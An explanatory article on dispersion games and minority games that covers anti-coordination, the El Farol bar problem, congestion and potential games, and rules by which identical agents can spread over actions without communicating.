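# Dispersion Games and Minority Games: Choosing the Least Crowded Action and the Limits of Maximal Dispersion

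## What are dispersion games and minority games?

A dispersion game models a group whose members do best when they spread out. Several agents simultaneously pick one action each from a common list, and each would rather share her action with few others than with many. The best-known version with only two actions is the minority game, in which an odd number of agents each pick a side and those on the smaller side win. Both come from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which what one agent gets depends on what the others do. Economists, physicists and computer scientists have studied these games because the same problem arises when users spread jobs over servers (load balancing), firms look for a market niche with few rivals, transmitters need a free radio channel, and robots on a football team divide up roles.

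### Two agents who want to differ

The two-agent game is usually called *anti-coordination*. *Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings* (2013) gives the simplest form, in which each agent picks one of two actions and both get a payoff of 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose alike. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for an agent. If the agents are Ann and Ben and the actions are Left and Right, the game can be written in four cells, with Ann's payoff before Ben's.

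| | Ben: Left | Ben: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: Right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each cell is an outcome, a full list of who chose which action. An agent plays a pure strategy by choosing one action with certainty, and a mixed strategy by choosing at random with set probabilities. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no agent could gain by changing her choice while the others keep theirs. Ann on Left and Ben on Right is an equilibrium because whoever switches sees her or his payoff drop from 1 to 0. Ann on Right and Ben on Left is an equilibrium for the same reason. Both on Left is not an equilibrium, because either of them could gain by switching alone.

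There is also a mixed-strategy equilibrium. If Ben picks Left with probability q, Ann earns 1 − q on average by picking Left and q by picking Right. She is willing to randomize only if these are equal, so q = 1/2. By the same reasoning, Ann must also pick Left with probability 1/2. They then choose different actions half the time, so their total payoff averages 1, compared with 2 in either pure equilibrium.

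Ann and Ben might settle for the coin toss because the game is symmetric. Swapping the two agents, or the names of the two actions, changes nothing. Each pure equilibrium requires them to choose different actions, but Ann can't tell from the game which role is hers. The coin toss is the only equilibrium that treats them alike, and on average it gives them half the payoff they could have had.

Random choice is a better way to avoid another agent's action when there are more actions to choose from. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that an agent trying to differ from another can guarantee an expected payoff of (n − 1)/n by picking uniformly at random from n actions, and that no strategy guarantees more. With ten actions, that is 0.9. An agent trying to match can guarantee only 1/n, or 0.1. Agents trying to differ do worst when both follow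 the same fixed rule on the same information, because they choose the same action every time.

### Why differing is not matching in disguise

A coordination game rewards agents for choosing the same action. If Ben swaps the names of his two actions, the 1s in the table move to the cells where the names match, and the anti-coordination game becomes a coordination game. With two agents and two actions, the two games are therefore mathematically equivalent.

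Renaming one player's actions turns a two-player, two-action dispersion game into a matching game, but real players do not find the two games the same. Ballestero and colleagues illustrate this with Heads or Tails, a game from the economist Thomas Schelling in which two people win if they name the same side of a coin. People do well by both saying heads. If they must name different sides, saying "heads" doesn't help, because they would first have to settle which of them says it. The renaming works only for someone who knows whose actions to rename, and two agents in the same position cannot settle that without some outside cue.

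The game of matching actions and the game of choosing different ones are not equivalent, even in theory, when two agents each have more than two actions. Renaming actions doesn't change the number of pure equilibria, so two games that differ only in action names must have equally many. Ballestero and colleagues find that with two agents and n actions, matching has n pure equilibria and differing has n(n − 1). These counts are equal only when n is 2. With five actions, they are 5 and 20.

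Adding a third agent also breaks the equivalence, even with only two actions. Of the eight possible outcomes, two have all three agents choosing the same action. The other six have the split {2,1}, with two agents on one action and one on the other, which is as spread out as three agents can be across two actions. Swapping the names of the third agent's actions in the three-agent matching game produces a game that rewards the agents when the first two agree and the third differs. This fixes the third agent as the odd one out, whereas any agent can be the odd one out when the agents only want to spread out.

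Ten agents with ten actions can all choose the same action in 10 ways, and can each choose a different action in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways. One can still describe spreading out as a coordination problem in which the agents must all settle on the same one of these assignments. But the number of assignments grows so fast with the size of the group that this description does little to help them.

Shared expectations are self-defeating in these games, whereas in a matching game they are self-fulfilling. Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, give the example of commuters choosing between two roads. If all of them believe that the others will take road A, nobody takes it, and the belief is wrong.

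### The bar and the minority

The economist W. Brian Arthur based a famous problem on that self-defeating loop in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). He took it from El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursday nights. Each week 100 people decide independently whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. They cannot talk beforehand and know only how many came in past weeks. A person goes if she expects fewer than 60 and stays home if she expects more.

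Arthur wanted a case in which logic cannot yield the right forecast. Many forecasts fit the same attendance record, and any forecast that everyone adopted would make itself wrong, so people have to use rules of thumb and drop the ones that stop working. He did not specify the payoffs exactly, remarking that they need not differ much on either side of 60. Later writers do specify them. In *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026), a person gains U if she goes and attendance stays within the limit, loses C if she goes and attendance exceeds it, and gets 0 if she stays at home.

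Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues, in *Statistical mechanics of competitive resource allocation using agent-based models*, say that if the 100 people choose only once, the equilibrium is for everyone to go with probability 0.6, the number of seats divided by the number of people. This is about right if the gain U from a good evening equals the loss C from a bad one. A person is indifferent about going when her chance of a good evening is C/(U + C), so if U is larger than C, people will go with a somewhat higher probability than 0.6.

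The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the problem into a game in 1997, as Arthur notes in *The El Farol Bar Problem*. In their paper, *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, each player independently chooses side A or side B, and the number of players is odd so that there can't be a tie. Those on the less crowded side win one point each, and the others get nothing. The players play repeatedly and base their choices on a public record of which side won, which doesn't include the attendance. Most later research concerns this repeated play.

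The minority game lowers El Farol's capacity from 60% to half and makes the two options alike. The change in capacity seems to matter little, since Challet and Zhang also tried Arthur's 60% and report similar results. Making the options alike changes the structure of the game more. In El Farol, staying at home on a Thursday gives the same payoff however many others do it. Kets and Voorneveld point to this feature in market entry games, where a firm can always take the safe option of staying out. The minority game has no safe option, because the payoff on each side depends on how many others choose it.

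A minority game also always has losers. With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win. In the original rules, each winner gets one point regardless of how many others win. The group therefore collects 500 points if 500 players win, but only one if a single player chooses differently from the other 1,000.

Some versions use graded payoffs instead. Chakraborti and colleagues write the two choices as −1 and +1, call their sum A, and pay each agent minus her own choice times A. With three agents split {2,1}, the lone agent gets 1 and the other two get −1 each. If all three choose the same side, each gets −3. The payoffs thus depend on the size of the majority, and they always add up to −A². Kets and Voorneveld likewise let a player's payoff fall with every additional player on her side. The name "minority game" therefore covers both a win-or-lose game and games with graded payoffs, and results about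 one do not automatically apply to the other.

### The general game

Dispersion games, unlike minority games, are not limited to two actions. The idea of spreading out as a problem for agents who cannot communicate goes back to Alpern and Reyniers, according to *Accelerating Network-Agent Dispersion* (2026). The general game comes from the computer scientists Trond Grenager, Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham, who described it in 2002, according to Cigler and Faltings's *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (2014). It has any number of agents and actions, and agents prefer the actions that the fewest others choose. They aim for a maximal-dispersion outcome, in which no agent can switch to an action that would then have fewer agents than her current action has now.

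El Farol fits this pattern only loosely. People there avoid a crowd, but if 100 people split evenly, with 50 at the bar and 50 at home, someone at home would still gain by going out. Going out and staying home aren't interchangeable, so the split at which nobody would gain by switching is uneven.

| Game | Number of actions | Are the actions alike? | What an agent's payoff depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
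| Dispersion game | Any | In the standard case | The size of the crowd on her action, or how well the whole group is spread |
| El Farol bar problem | Two: go or stay at home | No, home pays the same regardless | Whether the crowd at the bar passes the 60% mark; nothing if she stays at home |
| Minority game | Two | Yes | Only which side is smaller, in the original rules; the size of the crowd in graded versions |

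### Common and selfish preferences

The definition of a dispersion game does not specify whose interests an agent pursues. Suppose several users each choose a server for their work. If they all belong to one organisation, they care about how much the organisation gets done, which is highest when the load is spread as widely as possible. They all rank the outcomes in the same order, so they have common preferences. If the users are strangers, each may care only about how many others are on her own server, and such agents are called selfish. Many real users will be somewhere in between.

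Selfish and common preferences can lead to different rankings of outcomes, even with only four users and three servers. In one outcome, the loads are {2,1,1} and a certain user shares her server with one other person. In another, the loads are {3,1,0} and she has a server to herself, while the other three users share a second server and the third is idle. If she is selfish, she prefers {3,1,0} because she is alone. If she has common preferences, she prefers {2,1,1} because no server is idle and no three people are queuing for the same one. This distinction matters in the minority game, where players are selfish by definition, but not in the two-agent game, where Ann and Ben always receive the same payoff.

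### Congestion games

The selfish versions belong to a wider family called congestion games, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. In a congestion game, each player chooses a combination of facilities from a common set. Each facility gives its users a positive or negative payoff that depends only on how many players use it, and a player's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the facilities she chose. For example, drivers choose routes made up of roads, and the delay on each road depends only on how many cars use it.

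Ieong, McGrew and colleagues (2005), in *Fast and Compact*, study the special case in which every player picks exactly one facility, and call it a singleton congestion game. A selfish dispersion game is a singleton congestion game in which the payoff from an action never rises with the number of players who choose it. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, includes this condition in his definition. The minority game satisfies it, since with 1,001 players, each player on a side gets 1 if at most 500 players chose that side and 0 otherwise. El Farol also satisfies it, because the payoff for staying home is constant. Milchtaich gives the example of an experiment by the biologist Manfred Milinski, in which six sticklebacks were fed at both ends of their tank. On average, they divided themselves in proportion to the supply at each end, so that no fish could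 have fed faster by swimming across.

The family is broader than that. Ieong and colleagues allow facilities that get cheaper with more users, such as a supplier with economies of scale, so players may want to crowd together. Dispersion games with common preferences do not fit Rosenthal's definition as they stand, because a user who is alone on a server has the same load in {2,1,1} and {3,1,0} but ranks the two outcomes differently.

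For every game in this family, Rosenthal found a single number, now known as a potential, that changes by exactly a player's own gain or loss whenever she alone moves. It is the sum, over all facilities, of the payoffs each facility would give a player at a load of one, a load of two and so on up to its actual load.

Suppose six users share three servers, and a server with m users gives each of them 1/m. At loads {4,2,0} the potential is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) + (1 + 1/2), about 3.58. If a user moves from the most crowded server to the idle one, their share rises by 0.75, from 1/4 to 1, and the potential rises to 4.33 at {3,2,1}. If another user then moves from the server with three users to the server with one, the potential reaches 4.5 at {2,2,2}, where a further move would cut the mover's share from 1/2 to 1/3. Each selfish move raises the potential and there are finitely many outcomes,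 so selfish moves must eventually stop, and they can stop only at a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

Cigler and Faltings place the minority game, the dispersion game and their own radio-channel game in the still larger class of potential games. Games with common preferences belong to this class because the payoff that everyone shares can serve as the potential.

The argument needs the agents to move one at a time. At {4,2,0}, all four users on the crowded server can see that another server is idle. If they all switch to it at once, the loads are {4,2,0} again.

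## What is a maximal-dispersion outcome, and is it an equilibrium?

The six users of three servers stopped moving when they reached {2,2,2}, which spreads them as evenly as possible. This is a maximal-dispersion outcome, which Grenager, Powers and Shoham (2002) define in *Dispersion Games* as one where no agent, by moving alone, could reach an action with a smaller load than her present one, counting herself in both loads.

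In judging a move, an agent counts herself at her destination. If three agents split {2,1}, an agent in the pair who moved to the other action would still share an action with one other agent. So {2,1} is a maximal-dispersion outcome. {3,0} is not, because any of the three could have the empty action to herself.

### Loads that differ by at most one

An outcome satisfies the definition exactly when the fullest and emptiest actions differ by at most one agent. Suppose the fullest action holds x agents and the emptiest holds y. If an agent moved from the fullest to the emptiest, the emptiest would then hold y + 1 agents, so the definition requires x ≤ y + 1. No other pair of actions has a larger difference, so if the condition holds for this pair, it holds for every possible move. If instead x ≥ y + 2, any agent on the fullest action could move to the emptiest and be on a less crowded action,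 so the outcome does not satisfy the definition.

With n agents and c actions, divide n by c to get a quotient q and a remainder r. In a maximal-dispersion outcome, r of the actions hold q + 1 agents and the others hold q. For example, eleven agents on four actions must split {3,3,3,2}. The definition does not depend on what the actions are worth, so an even spread is an obvious goal only when the actions are all alike.

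Grenager and colleagues also count these outcomes. There are C(c, r) ways to choose which actions take an extra agent, where C(c, r) is the number of ways to pick r things out of c. Multiplying by the number of ways to sort n agents into groups of the right sizes gives

n! × C(c, r) / ((q + 1)^r × (q!)^c).

For three agents and two actions, q = 1 and r = 1, and the formula gives 6 × 2 / 2 = 6. For four agents and two actions, q = 2 and r = 0, and it gives 24 / 4 = 6. For four agents and four actions, it gives 4! = 24, because each agent must take a different action.

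| Agents | Actions | All outcomes | Maximal-dispersion outcomes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 256 | 24 | 9.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,040 | 50.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 3,628,800 | 0.04% |

The share of outcomes that are maximally dispersed depends heavily on the numbers of agents and actions. If four agents choose at random from ten actions, the chance that no two choose the same one is about even, but for ten agents it is close to zero. With two actions, the share falls slowly as the group grows and is still about 16% for 101 agents.

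### More and less dispersed

Grenager and colleagues also compare outcomes that fall short of an even spread. One outcome is more dispersed than another if agents can reach it from the other by moving one at a time, each time to an action that, counting the mover, has fewer agents than the old action had before the move. An outcome has maximal dispersion if no such move is possible.

This ordering leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. With six agents and three actions, for example, the only permitted kind of move from either {4,1,1} or {3,3,0} leads to {3,2,1}. Neither starting outcome can be reached from the other, so neither is more dispersed.

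Entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is divided, does rank {4,1,1} and {3,3,0}. It is the sum, over all actions, of each action's share of the agents times the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. {4,1,1} has an entropy of about 1.25 and {3,3,0} an entropy of 1. A more dispersed outcome always has higher entropy, but an outcome with higher entropy may not be reachable by the permitted moves. Grenager and colleagues preferred the ordering that ranks fewer pairs of outcomes, because it is more general and because each step in it is a move a single agent can make.

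The ordering compares full outcomes, which specify who chose each action, so it never ranks one maximal-dispersion outcome above another. For example, the outcome where Ann chooses Left and Ben chooses Right is neither more nor less dispersed than the one where they swap.

### Weak and strong dispersion games

Grenager and colleagues use these ideas to say which games with common preferences count as dispersion games. They give two definitions.

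In a weak dispersion game, every outcome that the agents like best is a maximal-dispersion outcome, but the definition does not restrict how they rank the other outcomes. In a strong dispersion game, the agents strictly prefer a more dispersed outcome to a less dispersed one. Every strong game is also weak, because for any outcome that is not maximally dispersed, there is a more dispersed one that the agents prefer.

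Grenager and colleagues use an example to show why they keep the weak definition. Three founders of a company, Alice, Bob and Charlie, must each take the role of CEO, COO or CFO. They share the proceeds, so they have common preferences. Bob would be a terrible CEO. Six assignments fill all three roles, and the founders' favourites are among the four in which Bob is not CEO, so this is a weak dispersion game. But the founders would rather have Bob share the CEO's job with Alice, leaving nobody as COO, than have Bob do it alone. If Alice moves from CEO to COO, the group becomes more dispersed but worse off, so this is not a strong dispersion game.

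The trouble with Bob arises because it matters who does what. Grenager and colleagues call a game agent-symmetric if nobody's preferences change when agents trade places, and action-symmetric if nobody's preferences change when actions trade names. Robot football can break both conditions. A team missing a halfback probably does better than one missing a goalkeeper, and a robot that is better at attacking should play up front.

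If both symmetries hold, the agents must like all the maximal-dispersion outcomes equally, because relabeling the agents and actions can turn any of these outcomes into any other. Alpern and Reyniers (2002) give a similar example in *Spatial Dispersion as a Dynamic Coordination Problem*. Some friends in New York want to cover as many as possible of the places where a visitor might arrive. If the visitor is equally likely to arrive at each place, it makes no difference which friend waits where.

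### Why selfish agents end up evenly spread

Now suppose that the agents are selfish and that an action chosen by x agents gives each of them a payoff of f(x), where f is the same for all actions and strictly decreasing. Then the pure Nash equilibria are exactly the maximal-dispersion outcomes.

The proof compares an agent's payoff f(x) on an action with x agents to the f(y + 1) she would earn by joining an action with y agents. Since f is strictly decreasing, she gains from the move if and only if y + 1 < x. An outcome is therefore a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when x ≤ y + 1 for every agent and every move, which is the definition of a maximal-dispersion outcome.

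Alpern and Reyniers's selfish version of their game meets these conditions. Each player tries to minimize the number of others at her location, which rises by one with every newcomer. A game in which x users of a server each get 1/x of its capacity also meets them.

Whether every agent would lose by moving depends on whether the agents divide evenly among the actions. With ten agents and five actions, each action has two agents, and anyone who moved would end up on an action with three. Every agent strictly prefers to stay, so the outcome is a strict equilibrium. With eleven agents, one action has three, and any of those three agents could move to an action with two without gaining or losing, since that action would then have three. The outcome is still an equilibrium, but not a strict one.

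*A formula for Nash equilibria in monotone singleton congestion games* (Sbabou, Smaoui and Ziad, 2011) gives another way to find the equilibria. Each action is treated as a row of places, the first worth f(1), the second f(2) and so on. The n most valuable places overall then give an equilibrium, in which each action gets as many agents as it has places among those n. For six users and three servers with payoff 1/x at load x, the six most valuable places are three worth 1 and three worth 1/2, which gives {2,2,2}. For four users, they are the three places worth 1 and any one of the three worth 1/2, so the fourth user can double up on any of the three servers. These three choices are the C(c, r) in the counting formula. The method also works when the actions differ in value, provided that all agents value them alike and no action's payoff rises with its load.

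Sbabou and colleagues write that the equilibria in this class of games also resist group deviations, meaning that no set of agents could switch together and make every member better off. They take this result from earlier work by Holzman and Law-Yone and by Voorneveld and others.

### One move at a time

Rosenthal's potential shows how selfish agents reach such an outcome. When one agent moves alone, the potential changes by exactly what that agent gains. If the agent moves from an action with x agents to one with y, Milchtaich's formula gives a change of f(y + 1) − f(x), which is positive only if y + 1 < x. So selfish agents want to make exactly the moves that make the outcome more dispersed, and each such move raises the potential.

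The agents must therefore eventually stop switching actions, and they can stop only at a maximal-dispersion outcome. All such outcomes have the same loads, though possibly on different actions, so they all have the same potential, which is the largest possible. This means the agents cannot get stuck at an equilibrium with a lower potential, as players can in many other potential games.

The agents also get there fairly quickly. Each selfish move from an action with x agents to one with y lowers the sum of the squared loads by 2(x − y − 1), which is at least 2. If six users all start on one of three servers, the sum falls from 36 to 12, so they make at most 12 moves. Listing the possible paths shows that they never make more than five, and the longest path is {6,0,0}, {5,1,0}, {4,2,0}, {4,1,1}, {3,2,1}, {2,2,2}.

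The number of moves and the final assignment both depend on the order in which the agents act. An agent may never move if others leave its server.

### The minority game

The original minority game does not meet the condition on f. With 2k + 1 players, the payoff stays at 1 for loads up to k and at 0 for larger loads. Tercieux and Voorneveld (2009) nevertheless prove in *The cutting power of preparation* that the game's pure equilibria are the splits of k + 1 against k, which are its maximal-dispersion outcomes.

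In a split of k + 1 against k, a winner who changed sides would join k + 1 others and lose. A loser who changed sides would raise the other side from k to k + 1, making it the majority, and would lose again. Nobody gains by moving, so the split is an equilibrium.

A split of k + 2 against k − 1 is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches from the larger side brings the smaller side up to k, which is still the minority, and raises her payoff from 0 to 1. Any more lopsided split fails for the same reason. With five players, {3,2} is an equilibrium, and {4,1} and {5,0} are not.

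The flat payoffs cause no problem, because whenever the split is more uneven than it has to be, a player who moves from the larger side to the smaller one still goes from losing to winning. Tercieux and Voorneveld's proof assumes only that leaving a majority of k + 2 or more for the other side raises a player's payoff, and that a side with k + 1 players gives the same payoff whichever side it is. It therefore covers the graded versions of the game as well as the win-or-lose one.

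Kets (2007), in *The minority game*, notes that there are 2 × C(2k + 1, k) of these equilibria. That is 6 of the 8 outcomes for three players and 20 of the 32 for five, in agreement with the general formula. Kets also notes that none of these equilibria is strict. A player in the majority gets the same payoff whether she stays or switches, because if she switches, the side she joins becomes the majority.

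This indifference connects the minority game's many pure equilibria. Kets and Voorneveld show that the players can get from any pure equilibrium to any other through a series of single switches, each by a majority player whose payoff does not change. Every outcome along the way splits the players k + 1 against k, so it is also an equilibrium.

Some theories of how players adjust predict that they will settle into a set of actions that contains every best reply to any belief about play within the set. Tercieux and Voorneveld point out that in the minority game the smallest such set contains both actions for every player, so this prediction doesn't rule out any action. If the set need contain only one best reply to each belief, the smallest sets are exactly the pure equilibria.

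An equilibrium in which players randomise need not be maximally dispersed. Kets and Voorneveld classify mixed equilibria for payoffs that fall strictly with load, and find that all players who randomise must use the same probability. If only one player randomises, the other 2k split evenly, and she can use any probability because she is in the majority either way. If more than one randomises, each action must have fewer than k players who choose it with certainty.

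With 2k + 1 players, no equilibrium has exactly two who randomise, because the other 2k − 1 must put at least k on one side, and both randomisers would then prefer the other side. With five players, there is an equilibrium in which all five toss a fair coin, and they split {3,2} 62.5% of the time. In another, two players choose opposite sides and the other three toss fair coins, which gives a {3,2} split 75% of the time. Equilibrium is therefore equivalent to maximal dispersion only in pure strategies.

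### Where the equivalence breaks down

If f never rises but is flat in places, every maximal-dispersion outcome is still an equilibrium, because an agent cannot gain from a move that doesn't reduce her load. But there may be other equilibria. Suppose a server can handle two users at full speed, so that f(1) = f(2) = 1, and a third user slows everyone down. Four users with three servers are in equilibrium at {2,1,1}, which is maximally dispersed, but also at {2,2,0}, because no user would be faster on the idle server. Of the 81 possible outcomes, 36 are equilibria of the form {2,1,1} and 18 are equilibria of the form {2,2,0}. Equilibria can be even more uneven where the payoff is flat from two agents upward, as when only a lone agent earns anything.

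Common preferences cause a different kind of flatness. In the simplest dispersion game that Grenager and colleagues describe, there are as many actions as agents, and the agents care only about whether they all choose different actions. Suppose four agents each earn 1 if they succeed and 0 otherwise. At {2,2,0,0}, {3,1,0,0} and {4,0,0,0}, no single move can separate everyone, so nobody gains by moving. The game therefore has 88 equilibria in which everyone earns 0, in addition to the 24 maximal-dispersion outcomes.

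In a strong dispersion game, a move that spreads the agents further always makes all of them better off, so the pure equilibria are all maximal-dispersion outcomes. If the game also has both symmetries, all maximal-dispersion outcomes are equilibria. Without the symmetries, some of these outcomes can be worse than others for everyone. Suppose that Ann and Ben must fill the roles of goalkeeper and striker, and that their team earns 3 if Ann is the goalkeeper and Ben the striker, 1 if they are the other way round, and 0 if they choose the same role. Both ways of dividing the roles are maximally dispersed equilibria. If Ben starts as goalkeeper, neither can improve the team's payoff alone, because it falls from 1 to 0 if only one of them switches.

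In a weak dispersion game, a maximal-dispersion outcome need not be an equilibrium. When Bob is the only CEO, Alice is COO and Charlie is CFO, every role is filled, but Alice can make all three founders better off by leaving her post and joining Bob as CEO. Maximal-dispersion outcomes do correspond to the pure Nash equilibria when agents are selfish, face identical actions and lose something whenever another agent joins their action. Cigler and Faltings state this correspondence for dispersion games without these conditions, and the founders' company is a counterexample to that general claim.

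## How can identical agents disperse without communicating?

Selfish agents who move one at a time always end up evenly spread, but they need some way to decide whose turn it is. Identical agents who cannot communicate have no way to decide this, so they all act at once.

Suppose four copies of a program must each take a different one of four jobs. If the program is deterministic, so that the same inputs always lead to the same choice, all four copies start by picking the same job, say the third. Each copy then observes the same result, with four copies on job three and none elsewhere, so all four make the same second choice. This repeats in every later round, so no deterministic rule can spread the copies across different jobs.

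Identical agents can disperse only if something makes them behave differently, and the usual remedy is a random draw. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) illustrates this with Ann and Ben's game of two agents and two actions. If the agents share one policy and have equivalent observations, any difference in their behaviour must come from something internal to each of them. The draw must also be private, because agents who all see the same random number are still alike afterwards (*Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, 2026). Private draws often differ, but two agents may draw the same value, and they then have to find out that they clashed.

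Agents with names or roles agreed beforehand would need none of this. Alpern and Reyniers give the example of a company car park where each space is marked with its user's name. *Position* (2026), a paper on teams of learning agents, accepts that fixed roles work if the best assignment never changes. But if the best assignment depends on conditions that no single agent observes, fixed roles go out of date and the team cannot reassign them.

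Agents without names to tell them apart disperse poorly if each makes only one random choice. When n agents choose among n identical actions and earn something only if they are alone, the only equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy is to choose uniformly at random. Each agent then collides with another 50% of the time when n is 2 and 61% of the time when n is 10. *Position* gives the limit for large groups as 1 − 1/e, about 63%. To do better, agents need several rounds and must use what they observed in earlier ones.

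### Six rules for repeated play

In 2002, Grenager, Powers and Shoham compared six such rules from the viewpoint of a system designer who installs the same rule in every agent and wants the group to reach maximal dispersion as fast as possible. They simulated the rules for groups of different sizes, averaged the number of rounds needed over 1,000 trials, and estimated how that average grows with n when there are n agents and n actions.

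| Rule | What an agent must observe after each round | Growth in the number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Naive random choice | Whether the outcome is maximally dispersed | Exponential |
| Perturbed fictitious play | What every agent chose | Exponential |
| Single-state Q-learning | The load on her own action | Polynomial |
| Freeze | The load on her own action | Linear |
| Basic simple strategy | Which actions have exactly one agent | Logarithmic |
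| Extended simple strategy | The load on every action | Logarithmic |

Under naive random choice, every agent picks an action uniformly at random in every round until the outcome is maximally dispersed. With n agents and n actions, a round succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ, so the agents need nⁿ/n! rounds on average. That is about 11 rounds for four agents and 2,756 for ten. The rule is slow because it discards partial success. If eight of the ten agents each have an action to themselves and the other two share one, all ten draw again. Discarding partial success matters little when a large share of outcomes is maximally dispersed. Four agents with ten actions need about two rounds, and 101 agents with two actions need about six.

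**Perturbed fictitious play.** In fictitious play, a learning rule from game theory, each agent assumes that every other agent draws from a fixed mixed strategy, estimates that strategy from past choices, and picks the best reply to it. The assumption is false here because the other agents are also adjusting. If Ann and Ben both start on Left, each expects the other to choose Left again and switches to Right. Their records stay identical, so without randomness they always choose the same action. Grenager and colleagues saw similar cycling in their simulations and stopped it by randomly raising or lowering each agent's estimate of each action's reward by up to 1%. The agents then always reached a maximal-dispersion outcome, but the number of rounds grew exponentially, even though no other rule uses more information.

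**Single-state Q-learning.** This rule comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn from rewards. An agent estimates the reward from each action and updates the estimate for an action whenever she takes it. She chooses at random, favouring actions with high estimates. "Single-state" means that she keeps one estimate per action, rather than separate estimates for different situations, such as different outcomes of the last round.

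The rule's success depended on how Grenager and colleagues set it up. Although they cared about the group's outcome, they rewarded each agent for a low load on her own action, because an agent can more easily tell how her choice affected her own load. They also set the initial reward estimates between the reward for being alone and the reward for sharing with one other agent. An agent who finds herself alone gets more than she expected and tends to stay, while one who collides gets less and tends to try another action. They list the growth as polynomial in their summary but describe it as linear in the text. When the numbers of agents and actions differed, the agents did not settle on fixed actions, but they soon earned close to the best possible average.

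't Hoen and Bohte (2003), in *COllective INtelligence with Task Assignment*, looked for better rewards in the same game. Agents rewarded only for their own results quickly reached about 80% of the maximum total, then kept competing for the last fifth of the tasks. Agents who split the team's reward equally did worse, reaching about 65% in larger groups, because no agent could tell how her own choice had affected the total. Penalising every agent who shared a task worked much better, but it drove everyone away from a contested task when one of them should have stayed. The fastest schemes therefore rewarded one agent on each contested task and penalised the rest. Learning agents then came close to the speed of the two simple strategies, while each used only information about her own task. However, these schemes give the agents outside help, because whoever assigns the rewards breaks the tie.

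Under the **freeze** strategy, an agent picks actions at random until the first round in which she is alone, then repeats that action forever, even if others join her later. With n agents and n actions, the last agent without a place doesn't know which action is free, so she finds it with probability 1/n in each round, which takes n rounds on average. The strategy also needs at least as many actions as agents. If six users of three servers followed it, three would eventually freeze and the other three would keep picking at random forever.

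The **basic simple strategy** comes from Alpern and Reyniers. An agent who is alone on an action stays there, and everyone else picks uniformly among all the actions that do not have exactly one agent, including their current one, so nobody joins an agent who is alone. If four of ten agents are alone, the other six choose among the remaining six actions, which is a smaller copy of the original game. When only two agents still share an action, one action is empty, and they have an even chance of separating in each round, however large the group.

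Grenager and colleagues devised the **extended simple strategy** for cases where the numbers of agents and actions differ. With n agents and c actions, the average load is n/c. An agent stays if her action's load is no higher than n/c rounded down. Otherwise she stays with probability n/c divided by the load, and if she leaves, she picks uniformly among the actions with loads below n/c rounded up. When all four users on the crowded server at {4,2,0} moved to the idle one together, the loads were {4,2,0} again. Under this rule, each of them moves with probability 1/2, so two move on average. Exactly two move 37.5% of the time, which gives {2,2,2}. For some ratios of agents to actions, the number of rounds still grew faster than logarithmically, and Grenager and colleagues had to modify the rule slightly.

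### Four agents at {2,2,0,0}

The basic and extended strategies can differ even when there are as many actions as agents. When four agents are split {2,2,0,0} across four actions, nobody is alone, so under the basic strategy all four choose uniformly among the four actions. Of the 4⁴ = 256 equally likely outcomes, 24 give each agent her own action, so the probability that they disperse fully in the next round is about 9.4%.

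Under the extended strategy, each agent stays with probability 1/2 and jumps to each of the two empty actions with probability 1/4. For full dispersion, exactly one agent in each pair must leave, and the two who leave must choose different empty actions. The first event has probability 1/2 × 1/2 and the second has probability 1/2, so the agents fully disperse with probability 1/8, or 12.5%. The chance that three or four agents crowd onto one action also halves, from 26/128 to 13/128, because nobody jumps onto the other pair's action.

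Alpern and Reyniers calculated that from {2,2,0,0}, agents need 3.10 more rounds on average with the basic strategy, and 2.98 if they use the better move once and the basic strategy afterwards. Grenager and colleagues report that the optimal rule has each agent stay with probability 0.5118, slightly more than an even chance.

Shared labels for the actions would help more. Suppose the pairs are on actions 1 and 2. If agents on action 1 toss a coin between 1 and 3, and agents on action 2 toss a coin between 2 and 4, agents from different pairs can no longer choose the same action. The four agents disperse fully with probability 1/4 in the next round, and the expected time falls to 2.67 rounds. They all still follow the same rule and don't need individual names.

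### Alpern and Reyniers's spatial dispersion problem

These calculations use a model that Alpern and Reyniers call spatial dispersion. It starts with n agents placed at random on n places. After each period, every agent sees how many agents are at each place and can tell places apart only by these loads. All agents follow the same rule, which depends only on the current loads, and aim to minimise the expected time until everyone is alone. The expected times in the table exclude the initial placement, so those for naive choice are one less than nⁿ/n!.

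| Agents and places | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive random choice | 1 | 3.5 | 9.6 | 25.0 | 63.8 | 415.1 | 2,754.7 |
| Basic simple strategy | 1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The difference comes entirely from having agents who are alone on an action stay there. Alpern and Reyniers proved that, among rules with this property, the basic strategy is optimal for two or three agents but not for four or more. With four agents, a strategy that uses the better move at {2,2,0,0}, where two actions have two agents each and two are empty, outperforms it.

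With five or more agents, the agents can also use the pattern of loads to divide up the work. Suppose five agents are at {3,2,0,0,0}. Under the basic strategy, all five choose among all five places and need about 3.5 more rounds on average. If the three who are together instead spread over the three empty places, while the other two choose between the two occupied ones, the expected time drops to about 2.4 rounds. Alpern and Reyniers call a distribution like {3,2,0,0,0} a dynamic focal point. The agents were identical at the start, but chance put them in groups of different sizes, and each agent can tell from the size of her group which places to choose from.

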